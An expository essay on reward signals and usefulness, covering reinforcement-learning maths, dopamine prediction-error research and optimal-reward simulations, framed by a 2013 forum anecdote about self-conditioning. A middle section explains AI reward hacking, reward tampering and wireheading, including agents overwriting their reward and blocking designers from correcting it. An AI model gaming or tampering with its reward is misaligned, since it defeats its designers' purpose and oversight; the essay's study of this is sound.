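# Matching Reward Signals to Real Usefulness, and the Risks of Altering One's Own Reward System

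## What does it mean to match rewards to usefulness?

In reinforcement learning, an animal or a computer program learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Engineers train programs this way, and neuroscientists use much of the same mathematics to model how brains learn. But the score can differ from how useful the behaviour is, so a learner can become very skilled at something of little use. Much of the research on this gap concerns machines, whose designers have to supply the score. Some people have also tried to close the gap in themselves.

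One such attempt appeared in 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The user d malik had opened a thread for "Munchkin" ideas, named after role-playing gamers who search the rulebook for a combination of items that yields endless wishes. A commenter there described snapping a rubber band on the wrist to suppress amusement, partly to be more productive. The commenter wanted to make "dopamine rewards match their actual usefulness". Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in how brains learn from reward. After two months the commenter reported feeling amusement 20% to 50% as often as before.

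This is one person's estimate, with no control. The commenter's motive was productivity, but they put a figure only on amusement. The same method had no apparent effect on two other habits, knuckle-cracking and lip-biting. The commenter advised others to think carefully before trying it, and said many people had warned that it could lead to bad places.

One person who replied asked whether humour isn't its own reward. Another thought the plan was extremely bad because the social benefits of humour are so large. On the other side, a commenter argued that nobody's level of humour is likely to be optimal, because no pressure has been strong enough to make it so. One reader remembered an account of someone who tried to train themselves with a shock collar and learned only to avoid wearing it.

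The commenter's phrase is unclear partly because two of its words are vague. "Reward" could mean the joke, the pleasure of hearing it, or a burst of dopamine, though reinforcement learning has a precise vocabulary for it. "Usefulness" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses what the action is supposed to be useful for.

### How a reward learner works

The agent is whatever chooses, and an action is one of the choices open to it. As it acts, the agent receives a reward signal, a single number for how good the present moment is. The reward function is the rule that computes that number from what happens to the agent. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The reward function is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there,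 so two diamonds and one rock give a reward signal of 1.

In ordinary speech, a reward is an object or event, such as a piece of cheese or a joke. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that what reinforcement learning theory calls reward is better described as a reward signal, which in an animal always comes from inside the animal. The machinery that makes cheese or jokes rewarding is internal, so someone could hope to make jokes less rewarding without changing the jokes. Singh and colleagues also caution that computational reinforcement learning is not a theory of biological learning, although it borrows from biology and suggests ideas about it. The same vocabulary fits people and programs, but a result about one need not hold for the other.

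The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In the standard theory a good policy collects a lot of reward over time, and is not simply the one that grabs the most at the next instant. Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. To add them up, one multiplies each by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step of delay:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 in third place adds 8.1 to the total. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

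An agent cannot know this total in advance, so it learns to estimate it. The value function is that learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. A simple way to learn it is to move the old estimate part of the way towards whatever actually happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (what happened − old estimate)

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves with each update. The quantity in brackets is a simple version of the reward prediction error, which neuroscientists have compared with the activity of dopamine neurons. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) illustrates the process with a mouse that hears a sound and then gets cheese worth 1. The mouse had expected nothing, so the error is 1 and its estimate for the sound goes up. The sound gives no reward itself, but it now has value because it predicts the cheese.

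### Four standards for a good action

An action can be called good because it brings high reward now or because it has a high learned value. These often differ. A visit to the dentist brings little reward at the time but may have a high learned value. But learned value is still only a forecast of reward. If the reward function favours the wrong things, a better value function only makes the agent better at predicting and obtaining them.

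A third standard is the agent's own considered aims, the ones it would stand by after reflection. This standard may not apply to a simple program, but it plainly applies to people, although how it relates to reward is disputed. De Font-Reaulx describes two familiar accounts. On the first, reward in humans is an innate signal triggered by food, sex or bodily harm. This fits the mathematics of learning well, but it implies that science and love are means of getting more signal, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. On the second, reward is the achievement of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. But it is then hard to explain where the goals came from, since acquiring a goal looks like learning, and learning already needs a target.

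De Font-Reaulx proposes that the reward signal is evidence about some further quantity that the mind is trying to obtain, much as a signal from the retina is evidence of distance. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even before taking a bite. One can doubt the proposal, since the further quantity is defined only by its role in the mind and is therefore hard to measure, and still accept that a person's reasoning can conflict with what they have learned from reward. De Font-Reaulx also notes that if the target is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, ordinary reward learning will not reach the target however long it runs.

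The fourth standard comes from whoever or whatever supplied the reward function. For a machine, it is the designer's objective. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot whose designer wants everything put where it belongs, but whose reward function only penalises visible clutter. The robot can satisfy that function by hiding things under tables, which is not what the designer wanted. For an animal, the standard is evolutionary fitness, roughly its success in leaving descendants. Singh and colleagues think play and exploration probably feel good because they contributed to reproductive success over evolutionary time. An animal need not know or care about fitness, and a person need not aim for it. Someone who wants no children and has none may be doing very well by their own standards while scoring zero on this one.

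So an action is useful only relative to some standard. The commenter of 2013 was thinking of productivity, which is a considered aim. Someone who defends humour by appealing to friendship has a different considered aim in mind, and an evolutionary psychologist asking what laughter is for would be using the fourth standard. These three people could judge the same joke differently and all be right.

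### The comedy and the tax form

In this invented example, a bookkeeper with a stack of overdue tax forms chooses every evening between watching a comedy and filling in one form. The comedy gives a reward of 5 that night and nothing afterwards. The form gives −2 that night, because it is tedious, and 10 when a refund arrives thirty days later. The discount factor is 0.95 per day.

With enough experience, the bookkeeper learns a value of 5 for the comedy. The learned value of the form is −2 + 10 × 0.95³⁰, or about 0.146, because discounting reduces the refund's value to about 2.146 on the evening of the choice. On a calm Sunday, the bookkeeper would rank the form higher, giving it 8 for the money and the end of the worry, and the comedy 1 for a bit of rest. This second ranking reflects the bookkeeper's considered aims.

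| Standard | Comedy | Tax form | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward that evening | 5 | −2 | Comedy |
| Learned value | 5 | 0.146 | Comedy |
| Considered aims | 1 | 8 | Tax form |
| Evolutionary fitness | unknown | unknown | unknown |

The last row reads "unknown" throughout because nobody knows what either evening does for the number of the bookkeeper's descendants.

The bookkeeper now starts learning, with both estimates at 0 and α at one half. The estimate for comedies is 2.5 after one comedy, 3.75 after two and 4.375 after three, and it keeps approaching 5. The estimate for forms never gets above 0.146. A policy of picking the option with the higher estimate, and occasionally trying the other, leads to comedy nearly every night. The learning has worked correctly, because comedy is what the rewards favoured.

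Subtracting 4 from the reward for comedy makes its value drift down from 5 towards 1. This cut of four fifths is as large as the largest reduction in amusement that the 2013 commenter reported, but no extra forms get done, because 1 is still more than 0.146. A figure for amusement therefore cannot be used as a figure for productivity.

Removing the full 5 changes the policy, but not immediately. The estimate for comedy halves with each one watched and falls below 0.146 only after the sixth, so the bookkeeper starts on the forms on the seventh evening. The stack of forms eventually runs out, and after that the same cut leads to worse choices. Comedy now has a reward of 0, so the bookkeeper chooses anything with a slightly higher reward, such as scrolling through a phone for 0.5, even if the bookkeeper considers the phone a complete waste of time and comedy at least restful.

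Alternatively, the bookkeeper could leave the reward for comedy unchanged and add 6 for each finished form. The form's value would rise to 6.146, which is more than comedy's 5. The bookkeeper could also keep the reward function as it was and raise the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99. The refund would then be worth 7.40 on the evening of the choice instead of 2.15, and the form's value would be 5.40, which is also more than 5. In that case, the bookkeeper's problem was discounting next month too heavily, not enjoying comedy too much.

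In that last case, comedy still earns the higher reward on the evening itself, 5 against −2, yet the bookkeeper does the useful thing. Rewards can therefore match usefulness without agreeing with it at every moment. To behave usefully, an agent only needs to learn a policy from its rewards that does well by the chosen standard. Singh and colleagues use a test of this kind, scoring a reward function by the expected fitness of an agent that learns from it, over a range of environments. The reward function that scores best may not simply be a measure of fitness.

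### Hacking, tampering and wireheading

The extra 6 per form can reward useless work. Suppose the learner is now a program whose reward function gives it 6 for every form it submits, even a blank one. It can submit ten blank forms in an evening and earn 60 without getting anyone a refund. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose. The number of submitted forms is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer cares about, and the program has found a way to raise that number without getting refunds. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) cites a real case in which a robotic gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object.

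If the program instead alters the stored count of forms, or changes the 6 to 6,000, that is reward tampering. It has changed the reward function, or the function's input or output, instead of doing what the designer meant to reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with its input. They also count it as tampering when an agent blocks its designer from correcting the reward function.

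Wireheading is reward tampering in which an agent directly increases its own reward signal. The name goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains through electrodes. Everitt and colleagues recount that the rats pressed it so compulsively that they forgot to eat and sleep, and suggest that hedonic drugs can be seen in the same way.

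Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, contrasts reward hacking with wireheading using a simulated agent that earns reward by relieving its needs, one of which is to pick things up. An agent that repeatedly drops a key and picks it up again is reward hacking, because it really does pick up the key each time, even though doing so is pointless. Pressing a control that sets its needs to zero would be wireheading.

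Researchers use these terms differently. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, while Everitt and colleagues distinguish reward tampering from gaming a reward function. Keeping the terms distinct is useful because the remedies differ. To fix the blank forms, the designer needs a better reward function, perhaps one that gives reward when the tax office accepts the form. A better reward function doesn't help if the program can overwrite it. In that case, as Africa and Ting argue, the designer needs an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

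### Tuning from outside and tuning by the agent

A designer tunes a reward function by watching what the program does, comparing it with the intended task, and rewriting the function. Evolution also shapes reward functions from outside the learner, though without a goal. Animals whose reward functions led to more surviving offspring passed those functions on. In both cases, the learner's own reward signal doesn't determine which reward function is kept.

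Self-modification, an agent's deliberate change to its own reward function, values or policy, removes that separation. The bookkeeper must choose among possible changes, and could judge them by considered aims or by how much reward they would bring. Adding 6 to the reward for each form is a good change by the first standard but a poor one by the second, because adding 1,000 to the reward for comedy would bring far more, and adding 1,000 to the reward for sitting still would bring as much as comedy with less trouble. A bookkeeper who can make the first change can also make the other two.

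Textbook reinforcement learning assumes this problem away by treating the reward function as part of the environment, which the agent cannot rewrite. That assumption may fail for a program whose reward function is another program on a nearby computer. It already fails to some extent for people, who can alter their rewards with drugs and, if the commenter's report is right, with rubber bands. The commenter was pushing a reward down for the sake of a considered aim, so the episode was not wireheading. Whether it was tampering depends on the standard used. The reward may have been doing its job by evolution's standard, in which case the commenter interfered with it, but by the commenter's own standard this was an attempt at repair.

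## Does dopamine track how useful an action is?

According to the dominant account in neuroscience, a brief burst of dopamine signals the reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If so, an extremely useful action can cause no burst because the animal expected the reward. The commenter of 2013 instead wanted dopamine to match usefulness, which treats it as a score for whatever has just happened.

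The full formula also counts changes in the animal's prospects:

error = r + γV(next state) − V(state)

Here r is the reward at this moment, V(state) is the learned value of the situation the animal was in, and V(next state) is the learned value of the situation it has just entered, reduced by the discount factor γ. Engineers call this temporal difference learning because the formula compares predictions at successive moments. When the animal's prospects improve, the error is positive even before any reward arrives.

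### A worked run

In this invented example, a thirsty monkey sees a light at unpredictable moments, then hears a tone, and then gets juice worth 10. All learned values start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the monkey adjusts each estimate by half of the error. No cue precedes the light, so the value of waiting for it stays at 0.

On the first trial, the light and the tone have no value to the monkey. The juice produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, which raises the value of the tone to 5. On the second trial, the tone produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, which raises the value of the light to 2.25. The monkey now half expects the juice, so the juice produces an error of only 10 − 5 = 5.

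| Trial | Error at light | Error at tone | Error at juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.05 | 3.38 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5.57 | 2.25 | 0.63 |
| After many trials | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |

The juice in the last row is worth as much to the monkey as the juice in the first, but it no longer causes an error. The response has moved to the light, the earliest sign that juice is coming, and two steps of discounting have reduced it from 10 to 8.1. If the juice does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

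Real dopamine neurons behave much like this. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single neurons in monkeys, including some from a task in which a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the monkey received its reward of juice. After several days they fired at the light instead, and the expected juice caused no burst. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. That moment came more than a second after the light, and nothing in between marked the time, so the brain must have been tracking when to expect the juice.

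Each of these responses appeared in 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons, so a sizeable minority did not show it even in the original experiments. The bursts also looked the same for a piece of apple as for a drop of juice. Later work found a quantitative match. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multi-step task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the errors that the formula predicts from the sum of several future rewards.

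Recordings alone can't show that the brain learns from these bursts. A better test uses an effect called blocking. Once a rat has learned that a light predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a sound that then accompanies the light, because the food is no surprise. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' genetically altered dopamine neurons by shining light on them, and the rats learned about the second cue anyway. Other experimenters inhibited dopamine neurons and produced the effects of a disappointing outcome. This is good evidence that the bursts cause learning, at least in tasks like these.

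### Which part would one change?

If the bookkeeper's refunds always arrive on the promised day, then on the standard account they will soon stop causing dopamine bursts, while a comedy slightly funnier than expected will cause one. The most dependable useful actions therefore get the smallest dopamine responses when their results arrive.

Forcing dopamine to match an action's usefulness would make things worse. Suppose a device gave the bookkeeper a dopamine burst of 5 after every finished form, however well the bookkeeper expected it. With a step size of one half, the learned value of a form would rise by 2.5 each time, so a hundred forms would add 250 to the value of something the bookkeeper considers worth 8. Learning settles only if the error can fall to zero. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a theory that explains addiction by errors like these, which raise the learned value without limit,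 though they note extensive debate about whether it is true.

So a person who wants rewards to match considered aims would have to change something other than the dopamine burst. The obvious candidate is the primary reward, r, because it is the only term that does not depend on earlier learning. Changing r also changes the values the person ends up learning, as with the bookkeeper who removed the reward from comedy and eventually started on the forms.

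A person could try to change the learned value V and leave r alone. If the bookkeeper's value for comedy were set to 0 overnight, the bookkeeper would choose the forms the next evening, because their value is 0.146. But comedy would still give a reward of 5, so a single comedy would raise its value to 2.5, and the bookkeeper would go back to choosing comedy. A change to V lasts only if the person avoids the activity or r changes too.

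Weakening the error signal would instead slow the bookkeeper's learning without changing the final preferences. If the signal were one fifth as strong as normal, the value of comedy would rise from 0 to 0.5, then 0.95, then about 1.36, and would still end up at 5. A bookkeeper who already valued comedy at 5 would notice no difference, because there would be no error to weaken.

Shrinking only the positive errors, by contrast, lowers the learned value of unreliable rewards, whether or not they are useful. Suppose a comedian is worth 10 on half of all nights and 0 on the others. The learned value normally hovers around 5, but with positive errors at half strength it hovers around 3.3. The same would happen to the value of filling in a form whose refund was uncertain.

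All of this assumes that dopamine affects behaviour only through learning, which may be wrong. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, reanalysed recordings from mice that licked in anticipation of water when they smelled an odour. Even on the last day of training, when the mice had nothing left to learn, they tended to lick more on trials where the odour caused a larger dopamine response (average correlation 0.33 in 14 mice). Between trials, with no odour present, spontaneous peaks in dopamine came just before increases in licking.

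The correlation is modest, and Hennig and colleagues found that noise in the animal's perception of the odour could produce a weaker version of it. The increase after spontaneous peaks also disappeared in one condition. But if Hennig and colleagues are right, weakening the signal would immediately make an animal less eager without changing its learned values.

### Wanting and liking

The formula has no term for feelings such as amusement. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, argued against the common view that dopamine is the brain's pleasure chemical. They separated "wanting", the pull that makes an animal go after something, from "liking", its pleasure reaction to getting it. Neither process has to be conscious.

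Berridge and Robinson measured liking by rats' facial reactions. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste bitter quinine, much as human newborns do. The researchers infused a small amount of solution through a tube into each rat's mouth and counted the reactions in slow-motion video. This test doesn't require a rat to want food or do anything to get it.

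They then injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Most of the rats stopped eating and would have starved even with food available, so the experimenters fed them through a stomach tube. The analysis covered the 12 rats that ate nothing throughout the test series. These rats had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two regions that dopamine neurons supply. Three had lost over 99% in both. Yet the group showed as many pleasure reactions to sugar as healthy rats, and more to a stronger solution than to a weaker one.

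These faces seem to reflect a real evaluation of the taste, not just a reflex. Berridge and Robinson tested this by giving eight of the dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet solution followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three such pairings, the rats gaped at the taste they had previously enjoyed, as healthy rats did. Rats still make similar faces after surgeons disconnect most of their forebrain, but they don't learn this change. The evidence from the three most depleted rats is thin. All of them came to show disgust, but one also kept its pleasure reactions.

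This result is also relevant to anyone who hopes to change a primary reward. Although the rats had very little dopamine, their reaction to the taste itself changed, which is more than learning that the taste predicted illness. Berridge and Robinson acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the rats could also have learned a new pleasure.

Rats can also be made to eat more without showing more pleasure. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, makes them eat avidly for as long as the current is on. In an experiment by Berridge and Valenstein, it did not increase their pleasure reactions, and if anything they showed more disgust. Morphine, by contrast, increases both eating and pleasure reactions. The two normally go together, which is probably why it is so easy to mistake one for the other.

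Equating "liking" with r and "wanting" with V fits the taste experiment fairly well, but not the hypothalamus experiment, where the urge to eat appeared with the current and without any new learning about the food. The lesion experiments also can't settle whether brief dopamine bursts carry a prediction error, because the toxin removed both the bursts and the slow background levels for weeks.

The 2013 commenter's figure for amusement is closer to a measure of liking than of wanting, and doesn't show how often they went looking for something funny. This is a practical problem because a person could dull their pleasure in comedy and still keep clicking on the next episode, losing the enjoyment without saving any time. Someone whose considered aim is productivity would do better to reduce the clicking and keep the pleasure. Berridge and Robinson studied rats' reactions to tastes, and wanting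 and liking may not separate in the same way for humour, but their review also concluded that people who take dopamine-blocking drugs still feel conscious pleasure.

### Challenges to the standard account

Fluorescent sensors now let experimenters measure dopamine release in a mouse's brain many times a second, and some of the results fit the formula badly. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn largely by looking backwards. When something important happens, the brain checks which events came before it more often than chance would explain. On this view, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the brain to look for its cause. The researchers designed eleven tests in which this idea and the standard account predicted different results, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, where support for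 the standard account had been strongest.

In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random moments, on average every 12 seconds. Their dopamine responses grew over repeated drops in every mouse. The standard account predicts that the responses should be largest at first, when the drops are least expected, and then shrink slightly as the mouse learns that sugar turns up in this place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they had not needed time to learn that sugar was good.

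In another test, Jeong and colleagues lengthened the wait between a sound and its reward from 3 seconds to 9. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the sound did not fall significantly, although discounting implies that it should. When the researchers removed the reward, the mice stopped licking long before the dopamine response to the sound disappeared.

They also trained mice on two cues in a row, as in the worked run above. The tone acquires a response before the light does in the table, but in the mice the responses to both cues rose together and only separated later. Suppressing dopamine from the second cue until the reward should have prevented learning, but every mouse learned anyway.

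These are serious problems for the formula in its usual form. But the formula depends on an assumption about how the brain divides time into states, and Jeong and colleagues concede that a different assumption might make it fit their results. They consider this flexibility a weakness, since a theory that can adjust to any result is hard to test. That seems fair, although it has also led to useful refinements. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which mice chose between two options whose payoffs switched without warning. Dopamine release fitted prediction errors best when the model assumed that the mice held probabilistic beliefs about which option was currently good.

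A later result from the same laboratory is awkward for the standard account in another way. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of 19 mice to expect sugar water after a tone. One group had 50 trials a day with 60 seconds between them, and the other had 6 trials a day with 600 seconds between them. The first group needed 94 trials on average to learn and the second needed 8.8, so both took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone also emerged in about a tenth as many trials in the second group.

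So most of the extra practice achieved nothing. The standard account could accommodate this by letting the step size α grow with the time between rewards, but it doesn't explain why α should grow in proportion to that time. Burke and colleagues found the same pattern with shocks, which are more like the snap of a rubber band than sugar water is. Someone who punishes every smile might therefore gain little from doing it fifty times a day. This is a guess, because these mice were learning what a tone predicted and had no existing pleasure to lose.

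The dispute continues. Hennig and colleagues describe an experiment in which one odour kept its usual reward while the mice also received extra rewards. Licking and dopamine responses to the odour fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when another odour signalled them. The standard model fits this well, and Qian and colleagues took the experiment as evidence against retrospective learning. A January 2026 reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, calls that conclusion premature because the mice may have treated the two odours as versions of one cue. In that case, every reward still followed a familiar kind of cue, and retrospective learning would produce the same result.

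Some dopamine signals may be unrelated to reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly low or mostly high. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, towards the back of one of dopamine's main targets, rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded side of the brain. The signal shrank as the mouse learned which movement went with which sound. It grew again when white noise replaced a familiar sound, but did not significantly change when the reward was larger or smaller than usual.

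Greenstreet and colleagues interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between the movement an animal makes and the movement it was expected to make in that situation. When they stimulated dopamine release there during a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice again. The mice did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the same stimulation, so the stimulation does not seem to have felt good or bad. The researchers found the usual reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum, near the front, in the same experiments.

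The experimenters left out eight mice whose signals did respond to reward because they thought the probes had probably missed the tail, and they used imaging to check this in six of them. This was reasonable, but it means that mice were included partly because their signals didn't respond to reward, a problem that doesn't affect the stimulation results.

If Greenstreet and colleagues are right, repetition alone can strengthen a habit. In their computer model, a learner with only action errors never mastered the task because it repeated its own random choices. When paired with a reward-based learner, it sped up learning and gradually took over. A bookkeeper who first watched comedy for pleasure might therefore keep watching after the pleasure had gone. They also cite evidence that habits stored in the equivalent region in primates last more than 100 days without reward.

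Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) report in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* that dopamine release in rats correlated with prediction errors even when the rats were learning that one neutral cue followed another, before either cue was linked to reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably in transition and that the standard framework must be either greatly improved or abandoned. They also call the basic finding, that dopamine signals can closely resemble reward prediction errors, one of the most replicated in neuroscience, so any new framework will have to explain it.

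Dopamine could mark a surprising reward, an event that needs a cause, an unusual movement or an unexpected cue, and it quite possibly marks several of these in different parts of the brain. None of them measures how useful an action is, whether usefulness is judged by fitness or by a person's considered aims, so which of them dopamine marks matters less for the 2013 proposal than one might expect.

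### When the reward itself is out of date

Sweetness is a reward that can mislead. The mice in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues wanted sugar from the first taste, which makes sense for an animal that needs energy. But Berridge and Robinson note that saccharin also makes a solution more attractive to rats, even though it supplies no energy. The reward is for the taste, which used to be a reliable sign of calories. People surrounded by cheap sugar have a related problem, because the calories are real but they already have enough.

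Video games are similar. Berridge and Robinson cite brain-imaging work in which a tank-combat game affected activity in regions that dopamine reaches, as cocaine did in other studies. The player has won no real territory and defeated no real enemy. An action can also be useful without being rewarding. A tablet for high blood pressure may add years to someone's life, but the patient usually feels no different after taking it, so swallowing it brings no primary reward.

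Sex remains rewarding when contraception prevents pregnancy. This is a misfire in terms of evolutionary fitness, but it suits a couple who don't want a baby. The fact that a reward has drifted from its evolutionary function, as with sex or humour, doesn't necessarily mean that people should want to correct it.

A more basic obstacle to correcting a reward is that nobody knows what the brain's primary reward function is. The formula takes the reward, r, as given. Schultz and colleagues say a brain would need a measure of reward to compute the error, but their model does not explain how the brain arrives at that measure. They do point out that an animal's internal state and experience both change how rewarding a thing is. Dudhabhate and Costa likewise report that devaluing a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it.

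Researchers can name the taste of sugar, measure a rat's reaction to it, and identify some of the circuits involved. They have no comparable list of inputs for a joke, which may be rewarding because of its surprise, the company, or something else. If a person snaps a rubber band against their skin whenever they feel even slightly amused, and feels less amusement two months later, jokes may have become less rewarding, or the person may have learned to expect a sting and turn their attention away before they can find a joke funny.

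## Is the best reward signal simply a measure of usefulness?

Nobody has mapped the brain's primary reward function, but one can still ask what a good reward function would look like. For a learner with unlimited foresight, memory and time, no reward function would do better than one that scores each event by how useful it is. Real learners have limited amounts of all three, so a reward function that rewards useless things can lead them to behave more usefully than an accurate one would. Most of the evidence comes from small simulations, in which usefulness means a score that the experimenters chose.

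### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues treat the choice of a reward function as a search. Take a learner, a range of environments and a way of scoring a whole life. Give the learner one reward function after another, let it live many lives with each, and keep the one that leads to the highest average score:

r* = argmax over r in R of E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning algorithm, memory and senses.
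- R is the set of reward functions that the agent could have, and r is one of them.
- M is an environment, and M ~ P means that chance picks it according to the probabilities P.
- ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the agent living in M with reward function r, and h is the resulting history, which is everything it observes and does from beginning to end.
- F(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number.
- E is the average over environments and histories, and argmax picks the r for which this average is highest.

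The winner, r*, is the optimal reward function. F scores a whole life, but the agent need never see that score because it learns only from its rewards. If F counts children, the most literal reward function, called fitness-based, gives 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. R always includes this function, so by definition r* cannot do worse than it. Experiments are needed to find out whether any other reward function does better.

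In the formula, evolution or a designer searches for a reward function over many lives, and the agent searches for a policy within one life. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture whatever is the same in every environment and leave the rest to learning.

### Boxes and worms

They tested this in 2010 with two simulations. In the first, an agent lived on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped once the box was fully open, so the agent had to open the box and eat on the next step. Open boxes closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of meals. In one version, the agent lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

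The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and on the state of the boxes. These were the winners when the food came late:

| Situation | Best reward function | Best fitness-based function |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

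The best function penalizes hunger less during the one step when a box is half-open, so opening a box is rewarding even if the box is empty. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them, so they had already learned how to do it when the food arrived. Agents with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Singh and colleagues graph the gap in fitness without giving a number, but the best function did better in both versions. Agents with some other functions kept both boxes open for even longer but didn't take the time to eat.

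Part of the benefit of a well-chosen reward function comes from making the agent try new actions and has little to do with play. The agents started with value estimates close to 0. If hunger gives a slightly negative reward, the estimate for any action that doesn't lead to food soon falls below 0, so the agent prefers actions it hasn't tried yet. A function that gives exactly 0 for hunger doesn't encourage exploration in this way, which is probably why the best function of that type did far worse than the others.

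The second simulation did produce figures. Its grid had three dead-end corridors, each three squares long, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only from the same square, and it planned as though its current observation told it everything relevant, so it took no account of where it had already looked. The reward function had two adjustable weights:

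reward = b₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is close to 1 for something the agent hasn't done for a long time and 0 for something it did on the previous step.

| Reward function | b₁ | b₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness alone | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
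| No reward (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

The best reward function gave novelty nearly seven times the weight of eating, yet it led to about 376 times as many worms as rewarding fitness alone. That ratio is so large mostly because the planner did so badly with fitness alone. Its model of the world predicted worms wherever it had found them before, and in most runs the agent got stuck. Random movement did better because it kept the agent moving, so it is a more informative baseline. The novelty bonus still led to almost seven times as many worms as random movement.

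The size of such a bonus matters a great deal. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) describe an agent whose fitness depended only on eating but that could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best fitness-based function penalised thirst, although water itself added nothing to fitness. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range around it worked well. Some of the other functions made drinking too rewarding, so agents were thirsty far less often but ate less.

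### Learners that cannot see far ahead

Suppose the bookkeeper now plans, but only one evening ahead. Each form takes three evenings: one to sort the receipts, one to fill in the form and one to post it. By the bookkeeper's considered aims, a posted form is worth 10 and an evening of comedy is worth 1. Sorted receipts and a completed but unposted form are worth nothing by themselves.

If the reward for each evening equals its usefulness, the bookkeeper compares 0 for sorting with 1 for comedy and chooses comedy. The comparison is the same every evening, so the bookkeeper never gets close enough to see the 10. After 30 evenings, the total usefulness is 30.

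Suppose we add a reward of 2 for sorting a new batch of receipts and 2 for filling in a form. The bookkeeper now sorts on the first evening and fills in the form on the second, because 2 is more than the 1 available otherwise, and posts the form on the third for 10. Thirty evenings produce ten posted forms, worth 100. This reward function is less accurate, because it gives 4 per form for steps that have no value in themselves, but it gets the bookkeeper more than three times as much of what they want. A bookkeeper who could see three evenings ahead would have reached 100 without the added rewards.

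Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, found the same pattern in the worm corridors. They let the agent see the worm from anywhere but limited how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that could not plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward function was. With eight or more steps of planning, the agent could always foresee its next meal, and no reward function beat the designer's objective of eating worms. At depths in between, a novelty bonus helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

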